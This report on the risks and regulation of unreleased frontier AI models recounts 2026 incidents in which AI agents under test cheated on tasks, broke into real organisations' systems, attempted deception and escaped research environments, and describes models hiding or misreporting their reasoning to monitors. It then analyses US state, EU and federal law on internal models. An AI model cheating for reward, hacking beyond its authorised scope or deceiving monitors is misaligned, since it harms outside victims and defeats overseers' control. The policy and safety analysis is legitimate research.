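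OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. During one run that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents increasingly tried to cheat on their tasks, and the training rewarded them for it. The test then gave them a strong reason to cheat, because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the group was attacking a real company and refused to take part, while others wrote much the same thing but carried on.

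OpenAI quarantined the model's weights and delayed several training runs. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their own report.

### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company.

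In the worst case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic did not find them until 24 July, at least twelve weeks later. It had stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day before, when it found the first suspicious transcripts. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

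The three models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned that it must still be in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. The unreleased model therefore behaved best of the three at Anthropic, but an unreleased model did most of the damage at OpenAI. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases that it had not set up as an experiment.

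AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. It also switched off the developers' hacking safeguards to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, including some attempts at deception. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but in the most serious case this was because a person noticed what the agent was doing and refused to cooperate.

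Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates probably exaggerate the difference between the models, because the runs were not independent: some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, which made them seem impossible to solve by permitted means.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed one more case on 4 August. During a test at Irregular, one of its models had broken into a real website under much the same conditions as Claude. OpenAI did not say which model it was. The named models were a mixture of released and unreleased ones:

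| Model | Involved in | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Model 1 (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, main part | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Unnamed research model (Anthropic) | One of Anthropic's three incidents | Not released |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One of Anthropic's incidents; 17 of the 19 actions at AISI | Selected organisations; the public had the same model, with more safeguards, as Fable 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One of Anthropic's incidents | Anyone, by May 2026 |
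| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face, smaller part; 2 of the 19 actions at AISI | An OpenAI product |

These incidents can't be blamed on secret models alone. All five models were running with fewer safeguards than a customer's version would have had.

### Missing safeguards and the number of users

A model can be better protected in public use than in its developer's own tests. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. Giving the model the instructions and software it runs with in ChatGPT could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own incidents. Both companies reached these conclusions in hindsight, from their own analysis.

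Testers have good reason to remove a model's safeguards, but less reason to run it without monitoring. OpenAI already used programs to monitor many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Safeguards make each use of a model safer, but release also multiplies the number of uses, so an internal model can be riskier per use and still cause less harm overall. Suppose a company runs 100,000 unprotected tests and one in 20,000 goes badly wrong, causing five incidents. If customers then use the model 100 million times, with safeguards that make each use 100 times safer, one use in 2 million goes wrong and there are 50 incidents. The real number of public incidents would probably be lower, since hacking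 wouldn't help with most customers' tasks.

A model can also develop a tendency to cause harm during training, before anyone has to decide whether to release it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 real training tasks it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy the program grading it. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the same hacking simulations. Withholding a model with this kind of problem gives a company some protection, but fixing the tasks before training would have been better.

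### Theft and sabotage

AI Frontiers describes unreleased models as both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious, overlooked vulnerability. They are the first to become dangerous in fields such as hacking and bioweapon design, and foreign governments and rival companies want to steal them. Keeping a model from customers does nothing to prevent theft, and a thief would get the weights without the separate programs that screen requests and answers on the developer's servers.

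Withholding a model can both lower and raise the risk from theft. A company that serves millions of customers has to run and protect copies of the model in more places, and those customers can try to distil the model from its answers. But a stolen internal model gives the thief abilities that nobody can buy, for as long as the company withholds it.

In early April, Anthropic judged that Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. Most of the teams had met the company's targets by early summer. Anthropic also prepares for its own models hacking their way out, and for attackers using AI against its systems. In the incidents it reported in July, no model copied itself out of the company.

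Sabotage could do lasting damage without anyone stealing the weights. AI Frontiers warns that internal models increasingly help to build their successors, so a security failure "could cascade through subsequent generations". Someone who secretly altered such a model might be able to corrupt the code or training data it produces. A model that is on sale poses the same danger if the company also uses it for research. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were looking for test answers and did not plan to alter OpenAI's models, but they gained administrator access to a research cluster, which is the kind of access a saboteur would want.

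### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI has long argued for what it calls iterative deployment, releasing models gradually and learning from each step. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) lists this among the principles behind the company's programme for security professionals. The reasoning is that a company can't foresee every fault, so it should find them while the model is still weak enough that mistakes do little harm.

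OpenAI, for example, deployed a model that can work on a task for a long time without giving up, but limited its deployment and monitored it. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, while this one often tried to get past them. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the limited deployment and monitoring allowed OpenAI to pause access, write new tests based on what it had seen, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access.

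That is good evidence for starting small, but it does not show that the public has to be involved. OpenAI found these problems inside the company, and outside reviewers can find others without a release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards on its products, though the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

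A few reviewers cannot try everything that millions of customers will, and an internal model lacks the record of public use that METR relied on when it judged Claude Opus 4.6. But learning from mistakes makes sense only while the mistakes are small enough to recover from, and AISI noted that the margin between failure and success in its own incident was sometimes narrow.

### A head start for defenders and a warning for everyone else

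The case for limited release is that defenders can repair their systems before attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic tried to arrange this with Project Glasswing. OpenAI's trusted-access programme was broader. In April 2026 the company said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, starting with a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues that a few American companies are unlikely to keep the best hacking abilities to themselves for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. If so, keeping a model entirely internal wastes time in which it could have helped defenders, unless its developer uses it to repair other people's software.

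Limited release also carries risks. Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on Fable 5, so they face some of the same problems as the testers did in July. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to use sealed environments, state clearly what the model may attack and monitor it continuously. It was preparing similar rules for organisations with access to Mythos 5.

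People outside these programmes have no such warning. AI Frontiers points out that the public, policymakers and independent auditors cannot see the dangers of internal models. The AI Futures Project objects to delaying public releases for the same reason. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, outsiders first learned what Internal Model 1 could do because it had attacked somebody. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

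A company can warn the public about a model without releasing it, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Governments and security teams would learn from published test results what to expect, though outsiders still could not look for flaws themselves. Much of the danger of an unprepared public comes from secrecy about the model, so restricting access more carefully would not remove it.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

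If the danger begins in training, a company that wants to reduce it has to slow or stop training. OpenAI did so twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

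OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and expand its monitoring. Monitors must now cover all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, which gives a company in a race an incentive to monitor less.

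Another incident occurred in September despite the new measures, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and stopped work on its most capable models on 20 September. The company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, in a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Apparently, even OpenAI's own staff couldn't use these models during the pause.

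During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without the monitors detecting them, which is more reassuring about the monitors than about the barriers. By late October, a wider review of its models' activity had led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

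The pauses were short, about 25 days in total. The best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since 2024, so even a complete halt in progress for that long would have set them back by about one point. OpenAI began training the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August, the day it restarted its largest run. If this was the same run, it produced one of the year's most famous results about a week after the pause ended.

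Anthropic initially took a different public position, although the two companies' actions were more similar. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios. By the end of the month, though, it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks and that some were still on hold. It had also frozen all changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, when it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating.

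### Should some models never be released?

By November some employees at both companies thought their newest models should never go on sale. Mills published the fullest account of this debate in Axios on 24 November. Her sources said reinforcement learning was making models better at cheating to earn rewards, and that the best internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. They said these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Several employees also thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and feared they would put profits first.

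All of Mills's sources are anonymous, and the article contains no measurements. It does not give the number of failed tests, the models involved or the rate at which they misbehaved. "Impossible to contain" could mean that a model escapes every time or that nobody can prove it never will.

Named sources support parts of the account. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company could rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, partly because the models were getting better at manipulating it. He also said that models could now do much more without writing down their reasoning. The September incident and the tests that followed confirm that agents could get out of OpenAI's research environments. But OpenAI said it found no easy way for them to do so unnoticed, which doesn't fit the most alarming version of what Mills's sources told her.

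An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

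People who want to keep the best models internal say companies could still provide the benefits by selling specialised products for business, science or mathematics without giving customers the full model. This would protect against misuse, and it might work well for a model that the company can control but whose safeguards criminals could defeat. If the company can't control the model, the most dangerous copies would still be inside the company, where they can do research and reach its systems. Some of Mills's sources concluded, more consistently, that companies should stop training new models.

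### Proposals to slow training itself

Pachocki (2026) proposes a less drastic version of this in *An Alien Mind*. He argues that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". He wants to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into standards that developers must meet before they continue scaling. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these standards. In the meantime, he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and says OpenAI will unilaterally hold off on further scaling when necessary.

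Pachocki also gives the best argument against his own proposal. He expects powerful AI to be available soon to people who mean harm, and thinks only powerful, well-aligned AI will be able to defend against it. A developer that stops too early might have nothing good enough to protect hospitals or power grids. Stopping can also hold back safety research, because several of its main techniques came out of work on more capable models. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, for instance, depended on building models that reason in writing. But he thinks these points must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

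Pachocki's position at OpenAI makes this harder to carry out. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he does not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research. In a race like this, each company would prefer everyone to slow down but does not want to be the only one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he had already signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development. Mills writes that Pachocki later proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, which Altman called the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

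Amodei himself called for a slower pace in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic's alignment lead quoted it in September and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Anthropic had set out its position on 31 August, distinguishing between two kinds of pacing. A single company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, as Anthropic said it had done by freezing its training tasks. Pacing a whole industry requires companies and governments to coordinate in a way that outsiders can verify. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon as possible.

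Verification may be the hardest part. Pachocki believes that computing power drives most progress. A limit on the computing power used for training would also be the simplest to check, because large numbers of chips are relatively easy to count. But METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, so models might keep improving quickly under such a limit. Inspectors would probably also need to see internal test results, which companies have so far shown only to a few outsiders and on their own terms.

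The capability gap would also narrow if training slowed and widen if release delays grew. If Anthropic kept its recent pace and doubled a three-month delay to six months, the gap on its own index would grow from about 6.5 points to about 13. Returning to its earlier, slower pace with the delay still at three months would roughly halve the 6.5-point gap.

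## Which laws apply to a model that is never released?

Product safety law usually starts to apply when a company puts something on sale, and most AI regulation follows the same pattern. But California already requires the largest developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but it is still unclear whether it covers a model that only the developer's staff use. None of these laws clearly requires a company to tell the public that an unreleased model exists.

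### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it is now in force. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model, whether or not it is on sale, if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained or started training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

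SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its staff use. Giving an outside group such as METR access to a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment either.

Three other duties do cover internal use. The first requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company handles risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

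Second, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another "reasonable" schedule it sets. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

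Companies submit the summaries, which are confidential and exempt from public records requests, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators weakened the bill by taking the risk assessments of internal models out of the public disclosure rules and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

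Third, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
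- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under these definitions, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived the company and whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

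Only California's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be a large frontier developer. The law's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Anyone without that responsibility, even a researcher who uses an internal model every day, has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

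### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amendment replaced most of the original with text close to California's SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the requirement for summaries on internal use matches SB 53.

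The differences mostly make New York's version stricter. The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has happened or, if earlier, when they learn enough to reasonably believe so. This could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where weeks passed before senior staff understood what one team had seen. In California, a company in that position might argue that it had not yet "discovered" anything.

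A large developer also needs the regulator's agreement to send its summaries less often than every three months. It must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. Operating without a current registration can cost it $1,000 a day. To register, the developer must provide its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to list its models.

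New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A company could avoid it for a particular internal model by keeping that model and everyone who uses it out of New York. The state also has no equivalent of California's whistleblower rules.

### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is a model combined with the software, tools and permissions it needs to do anything. The case that the Act covers internal use is fairly strong for systems. It applies to a company that puts a system "into service" in the EU, and it defines that phrase to include supplying the system "for own use". But for general-purpose models, the Act mentions only "placing on the market", which normally means making them available to customers.

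*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) argues that Recital 97 closes this gap. Under that recital, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model that does research inside a company nearly always needs such a system to read files, run code and use chips. On this argument, the rules for general-purpose models would apply once staff in the EU begin using the system.

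There are several objections to reading the EU AI Act as covering unreleased models. Recital 97 helps explain the Act but doesn't create duties by itself. It also makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Separate exemptions cover systems built and used solely for scientific research, and testing before a system goes into service.

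A company could claim any of these exemptions for its internal research model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that the scientific exemption should not protect a model that helps to build commercial products. That seems right for a model that writes most of the code for its successors, because the company will sell some of those successors. It is less clear for a model that explores ideas with no product in view, and no court has yet ruled on where the exemption ends.

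Location matters in the EU too. Pistillo points out that the Act can apply when staff in the EU use an internal system, or when they use the output of a system the company runs abroad. A company that kept both the model and its output out of its EU offices would have a better argument that the Act doesn't apply.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Developers that sign it must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risks. They must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report when they place a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing other models. If Pistillo is right about Recital 97, a company could have to submit that report for a model it never sells.

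| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Does internal use count? | Yes | Yes, if at least partly in New York | Unclear |
| Regular reporting | Summary every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Summary every three months, unless the regulator agrees otherwise | Model Report, if the model counts as placed on the market |
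| Who receives it? | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU fines come from Article 101 of the Act. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the EU could impose them from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began.

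### One internal model under all three laws

Suppose a Californian company with $5 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. From 1 February to 31 July 2027, its researchers, some in New York and some in Paris, use the model to write training code and run experiments. A better model then replaces it, and nobody outside the company ever uses the original.

Before February, the company needs a published framework that covers internal use and a current registration in New York. If it plans to use the model extensively, it must also review its risk assessments as the framework describes. On a three-month schedule, it then sends summaries to Cal OES and the New York office around the end of April and July.

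The summaries can be very general. Neither state requires the company to name the model, give its test scores, describe its day-to-day use or compare it with the models on sale. If the company uses several internal models, one summary could cover them all.

In the EU, the company's duties depend on whether Recital 97 applies. If it does, the company must submit a Model Report to the AI Office when the researchers in Paris start work. Article 52 of the Act would also require it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If Recital 97 doesn't apply, the company may have no duties for this model.

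Suppose the model deceives the company's monitors during ordinary work, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company has 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. Suppose the model later breaks into another firm's servers and copies some data, without deceiving anyone at its own company. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small, so neither state's definition clearly covers the break-in. The EU's Code covers "serious cybersecurity breaches", even by a model that is never released, provided the Act applies to that model.

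The public would probably learn nothing specific about any of this. The company has to publish its framework, but not the summaries or the incident reports. California will publish anonymised information about incidents once a year from 2027, and New York from 2028. A reader might learn that a model had deceived its monitors, but not which model or how capable it was.

### Three gaps in the current laws

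Kwon and Casper describe three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight. They compared the laws in January 2026 and found a version of each gap in every law.

The first problem is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require companies to review risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word, so a company could presumably call six months of daily use an extended trial. This matters less in practice because the summaries and incident reports don't depend on whether use is extensive.

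A bigger weakness is that the states require companies to summarize "any" assessment, but each company's own framework largely determines which models it assesses and how thoroughly. A company with a careful framework therefore has more to report than one with a vague framework. In the EU, it is unclear whether the law covers internal models at all.

The second gap is that internal models change continuously, while the laws mostly rely on checks at fixed times. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. Each change is small, but by March the model may be much more capable. In both states, the company itself decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The EU's Code requires an update when a developer has reason to believe that changes have materially undermined its case for the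 model's safety, but the developer makes that judgment too.

Events since January suggest that three months is a long time between summaries. Anthropic, for instance, finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. A summary written at the start of such a period could describe a model that staff no longer use by the end. Kwon and Casper treat both states' summaries as quarterly, but a developer in California can choose a longer schedule without the regulator's approval.

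The third gap is that regulators know only what companies tell them. An internal model has no customers to find its faults, so officials may not know it exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where a company must submit its plans for a trial before the trial begins. Neither state requires companies to provide the data behind a summary or has an independent way to check the summary.

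New York's registration rule narrows this gap only a little because it identifies companies, not their models. But the RAISE Act also lets the regulator consider additional reporting requirements, so the regulator might be able to ask for a list of internal models or for test results without a new law.

Outsiders have already shown that such checks are possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a report on the risks in February and March 2026, as Charnock and colleagues point out. No law required the companies to take part. Pistillo quotes a finding from the report that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

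Kwon and Casper suggest several remedies. Duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This would target the right models, but regulators would depend on the company to tell them when one of these conditions was met. Alternatively, duties could begin once the company had used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. That is easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless model that does a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that does very little.

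### What could companies disclose?

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that developers should answer about their internal models. They want developers to publish a short report and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers.

| Subject | Examples of what a company would disclose | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones; scores on tests of software engineering and AI research; share of internal use that runs on internal models | Competitors could learn about research strategy and new training runs |
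| Usage | Its tasks; how long it works without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Competitors could copy the company's methods |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and other controls; how the company tested them; results of tests for misalignment | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to avoid the monitors |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; which behaviour the company looks for and how it would respond | Companies might avoid looking for problems they would have to report |

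If companies won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with these four. How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models? What safety measures are in place? Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what would it do about them? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?

An answer to the first would be direct evidence about the capability gap, and it seems feasible, since Anthropic gave a rough one for Model 2 in August under its voluntary reporting rules. Test scores would be less useful than they sound. Charnock and colleagues recommend two benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but acknowledge that the most capable models may be close to the maximum on them.

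The objection about secrecy is strongest for computing power. If a company revealed that it had moved many of its chips to internal research, competitors might do the same, which would speed up the race. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing broad summaries and giving exact figures only to regulators or to reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. A company could also tell the regulator first and publicly name the model's family a short time later.

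On security, they say that a general account of how a company trains a model to behave well gives an attacker little help, but the details of a particular monitor could help a lot, so the company should send those through secure channels. Letting experts see these details also has benefits. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

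The cost is harder to judge because Charnock and colleagues don't estimate it. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. After that, it could reuse much of what it already writes for system cards and state regulators. They propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. When little has changed, a brief confirmation might be enough.

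Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to check whether a report is accurate, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, and the fine is small. Inspections like METR's would do more to keep the reports accurate.

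### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which would treat internal models quite differently. None was law as of early December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act gives the clearest answer, at least in the version announced on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, adds that the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. Neither state law contains a comparable power to stop internal use. But the secretary would first have to know about the danger, so Kwon and Casper's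 third gap applies here too.

Developers would also have to report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill grew out of a June discussion draft that did not require an incident to cause actual harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in might therefore have been easier to cover under the draft than under the state laws. However, the draft left out cases where a model deceives its developers, which both state laws include.

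Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A company that never planned a release would not need that approval. This could give companies a reason to keep a model internal, unless the bill's evaluations and its power to block dangerous models also applied to unreleased models.

The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would regulate companies' internal work most closely. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators in AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties. Under that liability rule, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI even though the main model involved was never on sale. The Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would affect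 models long before any decision about release. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months.

Kwon and Casper explain that an older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill would ban deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment to cover only models that leave the developer's custody, so the ban would never affect a purely internal model.

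In September, Trahan's office told Saxena that the FRONTIER Act would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. But by December, Transformer reported that none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. If that remains true, companies would keep sending their summaries to the states whatever Congress does.

### What a company can refuse to tell Congress

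On 10 August 2026, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about the three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026), the Texas Democrat who had led the request, wrote back on 2 September that the company had not fully answered most of the questions and had not released the logs.

Casar said Anthropic's reply left several questions about internal models unanswered. The members had asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed Anthropic model had acted outside its authorised container, the sealed environment it was supposed to stay in. They had also asked whether Anthropic had told the government, the affected parties or the public about those events, and which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Casar also wanted to know the current status of the unreleased research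 model involved in one of the incidents.

Anthropic told the members that its production safeguards would have prevented all three incidents, but Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test that claim without the logs. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold some of the material, since a map of the systems a model can reach would also help an attacker, but that is a weaker reason for withholding a count of incidents.

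Anthropic was free to leave the questions unanswered because a letter from members of Congress is only a request. A committee would normally have to issue a subpoena to compel an answer. SB 53 wouldn't have forced Anthropic to answer either. It requires reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risk assessments, but not logs or a count of the times a model has left its container. Casar gave Anthropic until 15 September to respond in full, but his letter mentioned no penalty for missing the deadline.

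Even if Anthropic had described the problem in a confidential summary to Cal OES, Casar might not have been able to see it. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries on internal use. Starting in January 2027, New York's law will allow its regulator to share such summaries with other government bodies.

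## When have governments limited who may use a model?

No American law clearly lets the government decide who may use a new AI model, and the bills that would allow it are still in Congress. In 2026 the Trump administration limited access anyway. It issued one binding order, in June, and otherwise relied on requests.

| Date (2026) | What the government tried to limit | Order or request? | Who kept access |
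|---|---|---|---|
| April | Wider access to Claude Mythos Preview | Objection, no known order | Anthropic's staff and about 50 organisations |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Order | Anthropic's American staff, under the order's terms |
| June | GPT-5.6 | Request | OpenAI's staff and about 20 approved companies |
| Reported in December | Research on breaking encryption | Request | Small teams at the companies, in one account |

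### The objection in April

The US government first restricted its own use. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and breaks codes, still had Mythos Preview by April.

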